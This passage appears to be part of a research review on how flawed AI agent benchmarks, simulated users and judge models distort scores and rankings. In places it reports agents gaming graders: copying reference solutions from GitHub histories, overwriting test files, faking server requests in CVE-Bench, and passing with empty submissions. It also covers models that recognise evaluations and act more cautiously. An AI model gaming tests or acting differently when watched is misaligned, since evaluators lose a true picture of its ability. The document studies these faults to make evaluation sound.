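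Oh and colleagues conclude that judge models overlook this kind of misconduct. The judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 4.7 out of 5 for being understandable and 4.6 for being competent, although it went as far as the user wanted in only about half of its tasks. But the judges and the participants rated different material. The agents' usual fault was also the milder one of not acting, as they made no valid attempt in 77% of the cases where the user had delegated an action. Researchers would have to show both groups the same logs to find out whether judge models are more lenient than people.

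All of these answers come from people who read about an interruption rather than experiencing one. They knew from the survey exactly how much time the help would take, which a developer often learns only after opening a message. A person reading calmly may also overestimate or underestimate how much a ten-minute review would bother them.

### Five days of real interruptions

In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added a feature to a JetBrains code editor that offered suggestions about code quality. They observed how 15 professional developers reacted to it during five days of normal work. The feature made 229 offers at three kinds of moment.

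Developers opened 52% of the 155 offers made just after they committed finished work, and 46% of the 35 made after they typed an ambiguous request to the AI. They opened 31% of the 39 offers made after they rejected an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62%. One participant compared these last offers to advertising.

The pattern fits the idea that people welcome help more at a natural break. But the content of the offers changed along with their timing, so the effect of timing can't be isolated. A developer who has just rejected an AI edit may be tired of the AI, whatever they are doing. Opening an offer also doesn't mean the developer approved of it, and only 27% of participants rated the suggestions as reliable. The sample was small, and the number of machines in active use fell from 18 on the first day to eight on the fifth.

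Still, the study recorded reactions that a simulated user can easily lack. Developers ignored 31% of the offers made after ambiguous requests, without closing them. In earlier interviews, some had said they often rejected suggestions because they were switching tasks, not because they disagreed. Their preferences also differed, with one wanting a review after every commit and another finding it annoying to dismiss the dialog. A benchmark with a single simulated developer would have to ignore one of these preferences.

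### Agents that recognise the test

Unnatural simulated users can also reveal to an agent that it is being tested. An agent that suspects a test may choose more cautiously than it would in real use, for example by asking permission for something it would otherwise just do. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues had models sort transcripts into tests and real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is considerably weaker than today's models. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline and 50% for guessing.

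An agent that recognises a test may not behave differently in it. A team could check for a difference by running the agent in the shadow mode described earlier, then rebuilding some of the same moments with a simulated developer. If the agent asks permission much more often in the rebuilt moments, the simulated score overstates its caution, either because the agent recognised the test or because the rebuilt moments left something out.

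### Calibrating a simulated developer

Simulated users work well for tests that need many repetitions, such as giving 20 agents the same week of work, and for situations that nobody would create on a live project, such as a request that could delete customer data. They also work well when the right answer follows from a stated rule. If a developer has said "ask before you change the database", a program can check whether the agent asked. Simulated users are much less reliable when the score depends on how people feel about being interrupted.

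Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation and then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people. The set should cover every type of work and include both easy and hard tasks. For a test of timing, it should also cover different kinds of moment, because a simulated developer can match the average and still be wrong about each kind. Seshadri and colleagues measure this sort of error with a weighted average of the gaps:

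$$\sum_i w_i\,\left|s_i^{\text{real}} - s_i^{\text{sim}}\right|$$

They group tasks by difficulty and compare success rates. A team could instead group moments by type and compare how often developers open an offer. Then $w_i$ would be the share of offers made at moments of type $i$, and $s_i^{\text{real}}$ and $s_i^{\text{sim}}$ would be the shares of those offers that real and simulated developers open.

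A simulated developer that opens 48% of all offers, whatever the moment, would almost exactly match the overall rate in the five-day study. But its rate would be 4 points too low after commits, 2 points too high after ambiguous requests and 17 points too high after rejected edits, for a weighted error of about 6 points. An agent that made offers after every rejected edit would therefore score better than it should.

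A team can also use the real sessions to correct the overall score. Suppose a simulated developer accepts the agent's help in 70% of 400 scenarios. The team picks 40 of them at random and runs these with real developers. The real developers accept the help in 24 of the 40, while the simulated developer had accepted it in 29. The simulated rate is 12.5 points too high in this sample, so the team subtracts 12.5 points from 70% and gets a corrected estimate of 57.5% for the whole set.

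Forty sessions leave a lot of uncertainty. If the real and simulated developers disagreed in 13 of them, the 95% range would run from about 40% to 75%. Forty sessions could therefore reveal a badly biased simulator but not distinguish two similar agents. Halving the width of that range would take about 160 sessions. Each agent also needs its own correction, because a simulated user can be more generous to one agent than to another, as PARE's results suggest.

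The team should use one group of developers to improve the simulator and another to check it. Otherwise the simulator may only learn to imitate the people it is compared with. Each developer in the second group should see each moment only once, because someone who has already read a payment warning, for example, can't be surprised by it again.

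## Do flawed scenarios change which agent ranks first?

A simulated developer can change which agent ranks first if it is more generous to some agents than to others. If it is equally generous to all of them, their scores rise but the ranking stays the same. Missing facts, bad labels and weak tests work the same way, so a flawed benchmark's scores, the gaps between agents and their order should be checked separately. Nearly all the evidence comes from task completion, because no benchmark of task selection seems to have published results from before and after fixing its flaws.

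### What 80.3% means if 30% of the tasks are broken

Let $b$ be the share of tasks that are broken, $s$ the agent's success rate on the sound tasks and $f$ its success rate on the broken ones. Then

$$\text{measured rate} = (1-b)\,s + b\,f$$

When OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate was 80.3% and about 30% of the tasks were broken. Even if the top agent solved every sound task, it would get only 70 percentage points from them. The other 10.3 points must come from broken tasks, so it passed at least 34% of those. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed 58% of the broken ones.

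OpenAI's two reviews give a range for that minimum.

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Tasks passed, at 80.3% of 731 | 587 | 587 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 (28%) | 105 (42%) |
| Tasks with low coverage as the main fault | about 30 | about 69 |

Low-coverage tests can let an agent pass a broken task, but neither column has enough of them to explain the result, so some agents must also have passed tasks whose tests demanded something the prompt didn't mention. They could have guessed the missing detail, remembered it from training or found the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. *SWE-Bench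 Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), which presents a repaired version of the benchmark, describes a frontier model that passed 351 tasks on which it had copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub. With GitHub blocked, it passed only 237 of them. The other 114 are almost 16% of the benchmark.

The formula doesn't show whether 80.3% is too high or too low. If an agent did equally well on sound and broken tasks, the defects wouldn't change its score. Most of the defects seem to have lowered scores. Of the 480 tasks that Dan and colleagues changed or removed, 403 had faults that make correct solutions fail, and 56 had faults that make a task too easy or let incomplete solutions pass. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain after the repair. The 480 isn't a new estimate of $b$, because nearly half of the changes affected only grading files and may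 not have altered any agent's result.

### When defects cancel out

For two agents, A and B, subtracting one measured rate from the other gives

$$\text{measured lead of A} = (1-b)(s_A - s_B) + b\,(f_A - f_B)$$

If both agents do equally well on the broken tasks, the last term is zero, so the measured order is correct but the gap is too small. With $b = 0.30$, a true lead of 10 points shrinks to 7. For B to overtake A, its advantage on the broken tasks must be more than $(1-b)/b$ times A's lead on the sound ones, or about 2.3 times for this value of $b$. B would need an advantage of more than 23 points if A leads by 10, but only slightly more than 2 if A leads by 1.

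Some defects affect every agent alike. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, agents must write a scanner that lists installed Mac applications. Agents that followed the instructions wrote scanners that reported "Sample.app", but the hidden test required "Sample". No agent passed until Dan and colleagues added the missing rule to the instructions. On 18 of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every agent configuration tested on the old version had failed.

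Other defects penalise a particular habit. The old grader couldn't run its hidden tests if the agent had edited a test-data file that the tests also changed, even when a correct solution required that edit. Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way. An agent that didn't update test data would have avoided the penalty. The harness can also affect the results. In 13 runs with the harnesses Pi and OpenCode, the grader crashed after the agent rebuilt part of a project using a version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) that differed from the grader's. This never happened with a third harness, mini-swe-agent.

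A test of task selection could have the same problem. Suppose 10 of its 50 scenarios leave out the option to ask a question. An agent that never asks loses no points, while one that would rightly have asked in six of them can lose 12 percentage points. Running the test again wouldn't reveal the fault, because that agent would lose the same points each time.

### Did the leader really change?

Better tests have changed leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, the harness TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code led live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview by 1.4 points. Stronger tests written by Yu and colleagues lowered TRAE's score by 16.6 points and live-SWE-agent's by 12.0, which moved TRAE to fifth place and live-SWE-agent to first. Earlier, *UTBoost* (2025) added tests and corrected the program that reads their results. Together, these changes altered 18 of 44 ranks on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller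 version of the benchmark, and 11 of 45 on SWE-bench Verified, where the top two agents became tied.

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, tested whether such changes exceed what chance would produce. They applied the corrected verdicts from Yu and colleagues to the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified. The correction reversed eight of the 18 pairs of neighbours whose scores had differed. But deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random also reversed about eight, with a 95% range of 4 to 11. Neighbours were typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart, so almost any change of that size would have reordered them.

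The correction still helped distinguish between agents. The better tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of the patches that each agent had originally passed with, a spread too wide to be chance. The top group, made up of agents the benchmark couldn't separate from the leader, shrank from 23 of the 30 agents to five. A buyer could therefore use the better tests to decide which agents to consider, but not to tell which of two agents ranked next to each other was better.

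*Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that there can be very little evidence for ranking one agent first. The two leading entries in its data each solve 396 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Both solve the same 378 tasks and fail the same 86, and each solves 18 of the remaining 36. None of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty differs significantly. On the full SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of agents, 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs differ significantly.

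Flawed tasks can therefore change which agent ranks first when scores are close, but sound tasks might not have established a winner there either. MiMo and Qwen, which swapped places on shortened requests as described earlier, were also about a point apart, and Ding's ranking stayed the same when tests with missing names were removed. Wide leads are more reliable unless a defect strongly favours one agent, as copied solutions can.

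Other choices can distort a ranking more than individual broken tasks. When Chen and colleagues capped penalties, as described earlier, 8 of 28 pairs reversed order. A different base rate can also reverse a ranking even when no scenario is faulty, as in the earlier example of alerts and quiet intervals.

### Ninety runs of ten scenarios

Random error also limits what a ranking can show, and repeated runs make it look smaller than it is. In Proactivity-Gym, each configuration has 90 runs, but these are nine runs of each of ten scenarios. If an agent misses the competing task in one run, it will probably miss it in others. A standard formula converts such clustered runs into an equivalent number of independent ones:

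$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $n$ is the total number of runs, $m$ is the number per scenario and $\rho$ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, the 90 runs carry as much information as $90/(1+8\times0.5) = 18$ independent ones. The 95% margin around a score of 50% is then

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{18}} \approx 23 \text{ points}$$

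Treating all 90 runs as independent would give a margin of 10 points.

The true correlation in Proactivity-Gym is unknown, but coding benchmarks offer a rough guide. Dan and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on the same 642 tasks and found that the task explained 32% of the variation in success. A correlation of 0.32 would make the margin about 19 points.

Running the same scenarios more times hardly helps. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.5, running each of the ten scenarios 81 times would raise the equivalent number of independent runs from 18 to just under 20. Running 20 scenarios nine times each would raise it to 36 and cut the margin of error to 16 points.

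Comparisons between agents can be more precise than this, because both agents face the same scenarios and some of the shared difficulty cancels out. A 20-point lead is fairly convincing if it appears in nine of the ten scenarios, but much less so if it comes from two scenarios where one agent always succeeds and the other always fails, because flaws in those two could explain the whole lead. Benchmark reports should therefore include results for each scenario as well as the average. The margins of error for single scores and for comparisons both leave out the disagreement between judge models described earlier.

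### The same model in three harnesses

A ranking of models can also be wrong because the models ran in different harnesses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (July 2026), Vats and Golev tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. They kept the instructions largely identical and gave every run the same 15-minute limit.

| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tasks solved | MiniMax M2.5: tasks solved | Tokens per solved task (Qwen, MiniMax) |
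|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 and 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 and 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 and 1,547,000 |

The harness changed the cost about fortyfold but the pass rate by at most 8 points. The 95% interval for that largest gap ran from 0 to 18 points, so the harness could still have a sizeable effect on success. OpenCode had no turn limit while the others stopped at 40 turns, and the harnesses count tokens differently. The breakdown of failures lists slightly fewer solved tasks than the pass rates imply, such as 17 instead of 19 for MiniMax in Goose.

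Larger studies disagree about how much the harness matters. Dan and colleagues found that the choice of harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in success. It changed GLM-5.3's score by 0.9 points and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but Inkling's by 7.5. Liu and colleagues found that scores for the same model differed by up to 29.8 points across public submissions. Those submissions came from different teams at different times. Three with the same harness and model solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks, so much of the range may reflect later improvements to the harness. The controlled experiments are better evidence of the effect of changing only the harness.

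The effect could be larger for task selection. Vats and Golev classified 14 of the OpenHands-SDK runs as failures in which the agent accepted a plausible but wrong solution, and none of the runs in the other two harnesses. The harness seems to influence whether an agent submits, keeps working or stops, which is a decision about what to do next. This fits the earlier finding that Claude Opus 5 prioritised differently in its two Proactivity-Gym harnesses.

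### Predicting success on each task

If models and harnesses had separate, stable effects, a benchmark could adjust for the harness. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, published in April, built a model on that assumption. The probability that language model $m$ in harness $h$ solves task $j$ is

$$P = \sigma(\theta_m + \theta_h - \beta_j)$$

where $\theta_m$ and $\theta_h$ are the abilities of the model and the harness, $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the task, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

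Ge and colleagues measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.930 for new combinations of familiar models and harnesses on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best version reached only 0.696 when it had no results from that benchmark to learn from. They call such predictions a coarse first estimate and warn that the two abilities may stop being separate as companies train models with specialised harnesses.

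Liu and colleagues found that in six of nine comparisons, the advantage of one harness over another depended significantly on the model, and in some the order reversed. A predictive model can predict task success very well and still put two similar agents in the wrong order, because most of its accuracy comes from knowing which tasks are hard. Predicting each task's average success rate, without any information about the agent, already gives an AUC of 0.852.

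The method alone can't distinguish a hard task from a broken one. If an unfair test makes every agent fail, the formula assigns the task a high difficulty.

### Choosing an agent on a budget

A buyer may care less about which agent ranks first than about whether it is worth the price. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (November 2026), Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 runs on the same 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The leader cost $170.78. Another run cost $34.16 and solved seven fewer tasks, a difference of 14.6 points, but 48 tasks were too few to show that the leader was really better. Across seven benchmarks, they listed the runs whose accuracy no cheaper run matched, and compared each with the next more expensive run on the list. In 27 of 35 comparisons, the extra accuracy was not statistically significant.

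The test counts only the tasks on which two agents disagree. If the agents were equally good, the probability that one of them would win all $k$ disagreements by chance is $2(1/2)^k$. This first falls below 5% at six disagreements, so the smallest statistically significant gap on $n$ tasks is $6/n$, or 12.5 percentage points for 48 tasks. In practice, each agent wins some disagreements, so the gap must be larger. A selection test with ten scenarios, each scored as one pass or fail, would need a gap of at least 60 points.

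Average scores for each scenario keep more information. Dong and colleagues found the same in ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests. The top ten models fell into three distinct groups when ranked by contest score, but into one group when judged only on whether they beat the median human.

Srinivasan and Menzies also looked for cheaper ways to choose an agent. The best was successive halving, which gives every agent a small equal budget, drops the worse half and repeats. It reached their target for $354, compared with $5,400 for running every agent on every task. The target was lenient because it accepted any affordable agent that the benchmark couldn't distinguish from the best affordable one, and the method had to succeed only 80% of the time. The study also replayed old results and gave the method the price of each run in advance. Under those conditions, successive halving was cheapest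 on six of the seven benchmarks and tied on the seventh, but it was cheapest on only four when prices were unknown.

An insignificant difference doesn't show that two agents are equally good. Srinivasan and Menzies could rule out an accuracy difference of 10 points or more for only 4.8% of the pairs. Flawed tasks add another risk to successive halving, because an agent that a faulty grader wrongly fails on its first few tasks may be eliminated before it can recover.

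### Do the errors multiply?

A benchmark can have flawed tasks, an unrealistic simulated user and an unreliable judge all at once. *Measurement Without Validity*, from August 2026, proposes a limit on how much validity survives:

$$V_{\text{total}} \leq V_1 \times V_2 \times V_3$$

$V_1$ is how well the tasks represent the intended ability, $V_2$ is how closely results with simulated users match results with real users, and $V_3$ is how well the judge agrees with an independent reference. If these are 0.70, 0.80 and 0.75, the total is at most their product, 0.42.

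In the paper, William Caban presents the formula as a heuristic, not a proved theorem. It assumes that the three kinds of error are independent. If one company's models write the tasks, play the user and judge the results, they may share biases, and the true validity could be lower than the formula's estimate. Caban couldn't calculate a total for any of the five benchmark configurations in the study. Most use a fixed rule as the judge, so there is no agreement between raters from which to calculate $V_3$.

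The inputs are also rough. For SWE-bench Verified, the paper sets $V_1$ at 0.59 because better tests changed 41% of the leaderboard ranks. But *UTBoost* reports 41% for SWE-bench Lite and 24.4% for Verified, which would make $V_1$ about 0.76. Changed ranks are a poor measure of faulty tasks in any case, since Dong and colleagues found that random deletions reorder neighbouring agents just as much.

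The product also can't be used to correct a score or a ranking. Multiplying an agent's 80% by 0.42 would assume that every error inflates the score, but overly strict tests lower it. If the errors affect all agents equally, the order can be right even when the total is low.

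## Which checks catch bad scenarios before their scores are used?

Correcting a benchmark's scores requires knowing which scenarios are faulty and which agents each fault favours. Builders can find many faults before they publish, and some of the most useful checks take almost no effort. Nearly all the evidence about these checks comes from tests of task completion, but most of the checks need only small changes to work for task selection.

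### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) turns the known faults of agent benchmarks into a list of checks, most of which are based on two conditions. The first, task validity, means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. In the earlier example of two tickets, a deadline that appears only in the grading notes breaks this condition, because an agent with good judgement can fail. The second, outcome validity, means that an agent that gets a passing grade really succeeded. A grader in the same example that accepts any message containing the word "export" doesn't meet this condition, because it would pass nonsense.

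Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and none met every item on reporting. The table shows some of the flaws.

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could overwrite the files that test their code | An agent could score 100% without completing any task |
| KernelBench | Tests varied the input values but not their shape or layout in memory | Score about 31 points too high |
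| OSWorld, web browser section | Websites changed after the release | One agent's score 28 points too low |
| WebArena | Loose text matching and an unchecked judge model | Score 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |

Zhu and colleagues report relative errors of up to 100% in benchmark scores. SWE-Lancer is the clearest case, because an agent could get a perfect score without solving any tasks. That possibility doesn't show that any published result came about this way.

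The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can attack websites. In trial runs, agents passed the tests for one type of attack suspiciously often. The grader checked whether a certain server had received a request, and agents could send one themselves instead of tricking the website into sending it. Fixing this and other faults reduced overestimation by about 33 percentage points.

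A benchmark can get full marks on the checklist and still contain flawed tasks, because many items record whether the builders took a precaution, not whether it worked. The website for *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* lists SWE-bench Verified at 100 out of 100 for task validity, but OpenAI's engineers later found 26 tasks in it with tests for behaviour that the description didn't mention.

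### The agent that did nothing

τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer wants something that the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, so the agent should refuse. The grader counts an unchanged database as success. Zhu and colleagues ran a program that returned only empty replies, and it scored 38%, ahead of an agent based on GPT-4o with 35%.

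The reference action in these tasks was correct, but the grader couldn't distinguish an agent that had read the rules and refused from one that had done nothing. A test of task selection can have the same weakness wherever the agent should stay silent, which could be most decision points in an ordinary week.

In the earlier example with a 5% base rate, a program that never speaks would be right at 95% of decision points and beat both agents, although it would miss every opportunity. Comparing the agents with this baseline shows that overall accuracy is a poor measure for this mix of situations.

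Builders should therefore run at least three trivial programs through the real grader.

| Program | What a high score reveals |
|---|---|
| Always silent | Silence is right so often that an agent can do well without looking at the project |
| Always act | Too few scenarios call for silence, or false interruptions cost too little |
| First option | The order of the options gives away the answer |

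Writers of three-ticket scenarios may tend to list the urgent ticket first. If they do this in 40 of 60 scenarios, a program that always picks the first ticket scores 67%, twice what random choice would get. Shuffling the tickets removes this pattern.

Programs can check a grader without using a language model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of τ-bench's grader that replayed stored runs instead of calling a model. The grader passed an empty run on five of the 115 shop tasks. When the test corrupted one database entry in a run that had passed, the grader correctly rejected the result.

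Some of these faults now have fixes. The checklist's public repository, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*, includes repairs for OSWorld and SWE-Lancer and a patch that stops the do-nothing program from scoring 38%. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since released a new version, described in its *𝜏³-Bench*, that corrects wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*, the new version came out in March 2026, and the maintainers now mark the original as outdated.

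A more lasting remedy for task selection is to credit an agent for staying silent only if it looked at the evidence first, as Proactivity-Gym does in some of its tasks.

### Replaying the reference solution

If a known correct solution fails, the fault must lie in the task, its environment or the grader. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) screened coding tasks by running the tests on the unchanged code and again with the human fix. The fix had to make at least one failing test pass, as in SWE-bench, and also had to leave no test failing. Of about 153,400 candidates, 21,336 remained, though many of the others were dropped because the automated setup couldn't install the software.

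One replay before release isn't enough, because tasks can break later. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents. Its builders had checked the tasks before release using human reviewers, language models and deliberate attempts to cheat, but the audit still found faults in 28 of them. In 12 of those, something outside the benchmark had changed, such as a software package or a website.

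Cheaper language models agreed poorly on which tasks had broken in this way, with kappa between 0.21 and 0.41. But every such fault made the reference solution fail, so replaying the reference solutions caught them all. This check can run automatically whenever someone proposes a change to a task.

Replaying the reference solution can't detect a test that is too strict, because that solution already meets the test's hidden requirements. In one Terminal-Bench task, the grader required the agent to leave every byte of a database file unchanged, but the instructions didn't mention this. Mismatches between instructions and grader affected 57% of the faulty tasks, more than any other type of fault.

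For task selection, builders would write a script that takes the reference action. At the second step of the payment example, the script would open the ticket, the build log and the chat thread, notify the developer and receive full credit. If the simulated chat thread appears a day late, the script fails and the builders learn that no agent could have gathered the evidence in time. The script should also check that an acceptable alternative earns its assigned credit and that a clearly wrong action earns none.

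### Can a model screen scenarios for clarity?

A scenario can pass these checks and still be unclear to anyone who doesn't know the answer. OpenAI had several engineers read each suspicious task, but doing that for every scenario is expensive, so builders have tried to automate some of the reading.

Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model on the human labels from SWE-bench Verified to predict whether an issue was clear. It was right in 79% of 413 test cases, but 329 of those cases had the same label, so always predicting that label would have been right 80% of the time. The model had still learned something, because its weighted F1 was 0.76, compared with about 0.71 for always predicting the same label. It was right 67% of the time about whether a task's tests were fair, compared with 56% for always predicting one label. They attached these predictions to the tasks and left the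 filtering to users, which is sensible at this level of accuracy.

Buchanan and colleagues used newer models, which could also study earlier agents' runs. Their system found 20 of the 28 tasks on the final repair list and raised 15 false alarms. It had helped produce that list, so this isn't an independent test. In a better test, people reviewed all 34 tasks sampled from another collection, Harbor-Index. Of the 14 tasks the system had flagged, 12 were faulty.

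Automated screening also missed several faults in that sample, including a wrong reference answer and a question with two plausible answers. These misses are concerning for task selection, where the reference action is often the most disputable part of a scenario. Automated screening is useful for deciding which scenarios people should review first, but it can't replace human review.

Pei and colleagues used a screening rule for scenarios that test timing. A model reads the scenario without seeing the reference action and must work out the most useful intervention from the evidence. The scenario also needs one moment when acting would be clearly too early and a later one when it would be clearly too late. The payment example has a moment that is too early but none that is too late, so it would need an extra step to pass. Hiding the reference action also helps with the earlier problem of requirements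 seeming obvious to reviewers who already know them.

### Reading the logs of a trial run

The next step is to run a few agents on the scenarios and read their logs, which record what each agent saw and did at each step. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, May 2026) did this for 13 models on τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The researchers first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed and tasks where stronger agents did relatively badly. Judge models then compared the logs with the rules and the expected answers, without seeing the official grade, and the researchers checked each result by hand.

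They found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had expected answers that conflicted with the rules, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had mistakes in the database or the grading. Another team had independently found many of the same problems.

Kirgis and colleagues measured how often a model would solve a task in all five attempts. The average rose from 20.8% to 40.0% when they left out the 25 faulty tasks, which implies an average of only 1.6% on those tasks. Leaving out 25 sound tasks that were equally hard would have raised the score just as much, so the case for dropping the faulty tasks rests on their individual errors, not on the higher score. The Princeton leaderboard's cleaned version, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, keeps 26 of the 50 tasks.

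Logs can also show behaviour that scores don't capture. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores, but simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the rules about four times as often. In a test of task selection, a log could show whether a silent agent had opened the ticket and decided to wait, or had never opened it.

An auditor who reads logs also needs to distinguish flaws in the scenario from mistakes by the agent. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) therefore instructs its automated auditor to report nothing if the task was fair and the agent wrote the wrong code.

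### Wrong failures and undeserved passes

Reviewers can use logs from finished runs to check the grades themselves. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (July 2026) audited 150 runs that had been graded as failures by five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and desktop programs. They concluded that 15.3% of the failure grades were wrong, with a 95% range of 10% to 22%. In 10.7% of the runs the agent had succeeded but the grader rejected the result, and in 4.7% the task was broken, such as one that required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery.

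These rates depend on who judges the runs. Two models and two groups of people reviewed the same 104 runs, and the share of failure verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. The audit also left out passes, so it can't show whether benchmarks are too strict or too lenient overall.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for undeserved credit in 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks, also in July. They looked for shortcuts that the test setup had left open and that had earned credit from the grader. Where they had a fair comparison, they measured the inflation as

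$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

Here $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ is the score on the same task without it, both from 0 to 1. In five such comparisons, $G$ ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. The largest value came from an empty submission that received full marks.

The share of runs with undeserved credit ranged from zero in five collections to 67.0% in Frontier Science, where agents mostly found the source papers and copied the solutions. Some collections contained only runs that already looked suspicious, so their rates don't describe whole benchmarks. On 53 human-labeled Frontier Science runs, the method had 94% precision and 76% recall.

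One of the comparisons resembles the first-option problem. The agent had to work out which variables cause which others, but the program that generated the data listed causes before their effects. Using that order raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639 without any causal reasoning.

In a test of task selection, an agent could take a shortcut by looking up the project's later history. For example, Expensify's issue threads are public, so an agent with internet access might find out which proposal the company chose in a SWE-Lancer Manager task. Builders should list everything the agent can access and remove anything from after the decision point.

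### What builders record about their tasks

The faults above are easier to find when a benchmark is well documented. *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools* (Berndt, Ralph and colleagues, November 2026) examined nine benchmarks that companies had used to present GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon. Eight had enough documentation to analyse. Seven of these report a pass rate, and most have no other main metric. The builders of only two had explicitly named the ability they wanted to measure.

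Berndt and colleagues then compared the information recorded for each task in the seven benchmarks whose data is public. Six record the repository, four the programming language and two the difficulty. The researchers stress that these gaps don't prove any benchmark invalid. But if a benchmark doesn't record difficulty, a buyer can't easily find out whether an agent's lead comes entirely from easy tasks.

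All nine benchmarks give the agent its task, so a benchmark for task selection would need to record different details about each scenario, such as whether the reference action is to stay silent, how many tasks compete, where the decisive evidence is and whether the annotators agreed. Readers could then recalculate the score for the mix of situations in their own projects.

### No leaderboard without an audit trail

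These checks help buyers only if the builders publish the results. Ganhotra proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail", under which every score would come with four things:

- the results of manual reviews, including what the builders removed
- the hidden requirements that the tests assume
- the measures taken against leaked answers
- a second score on any cleaner part of the benchmark

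The same norm would apply to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test but didn't disclose the test's contents or how it had vetted them.

Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees a score of 70% on SWE-bench Verified and reorganises a team so that the model can handle bug triage. Triage means deciding which bugs deserve attention. That is task selection, which SWE-bench Verified doesn't test. An audit trail should therefore also state what the benchmark leaves out, because even a score based on sound scenarios could lead the director to the same mistake.

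For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, released in August 2026, the maintainers fixed 19 tasks, removed eight with stated reasons, and kept a record of changes for each task. Users can tell from the version number what to do with old results. If the first digit changes, they must run the agents again. If the second changes, they only need to regrade the stored runs, and if the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

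Checking scenarios can be expensive because several engineers may need hours for each suspicious task. But baselines and replay require no reviewers, and reviewing a random sample gives a rough error rate. If reviewers find five faulty scenarios among 50 chosen at random, the true share is probably between 4% and 21%. Kirgis and colleagues argue that reading logs is cheaper than running more agents, because the judge model reads each log only a few times. Skipping the checks also wastes money. In an earlier summary of the Terminal-Bench audit, Buchanan, Linderman and Re calculated that 28.8% of the tokens in failed runs of the repaired tasks were used on work that the repaired version showed to be solvable.

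Published logs and labels could also leak answers to future models. This risk may be greater for task selection than for coding, because "stay silent" is easier to memorise than a patch. But builders can announce that a scenario is faulty without revealing its reference action. For logs, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access. The public would then have to trust those evaluators, which is better than trusting the company selling the agent.

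Over-strict cleaning is harder to guard against. Of the 28 faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 19 were hard and only two were easy, so deleting them would have made the benchmark easier. The maintainers repaired them instead. According to Terminal-Bench (2026), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most after the repairs, at 12.1 points. The ranking of 19 agents hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958).

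Reviewers of task-selection scenarios could mistake one that needs judgement for one that is unclear, especially if annotators disagree about it. Builders can keep such scenarios in the test by adding missing facts or accepting more than one answer. They also shouldn't copy Terminal-Bench's rule of removing tasks that all the latest models always solve. Like the difficulty filters described earlier, it would delete most quiet moments.

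### What a task-selection benchmark should report

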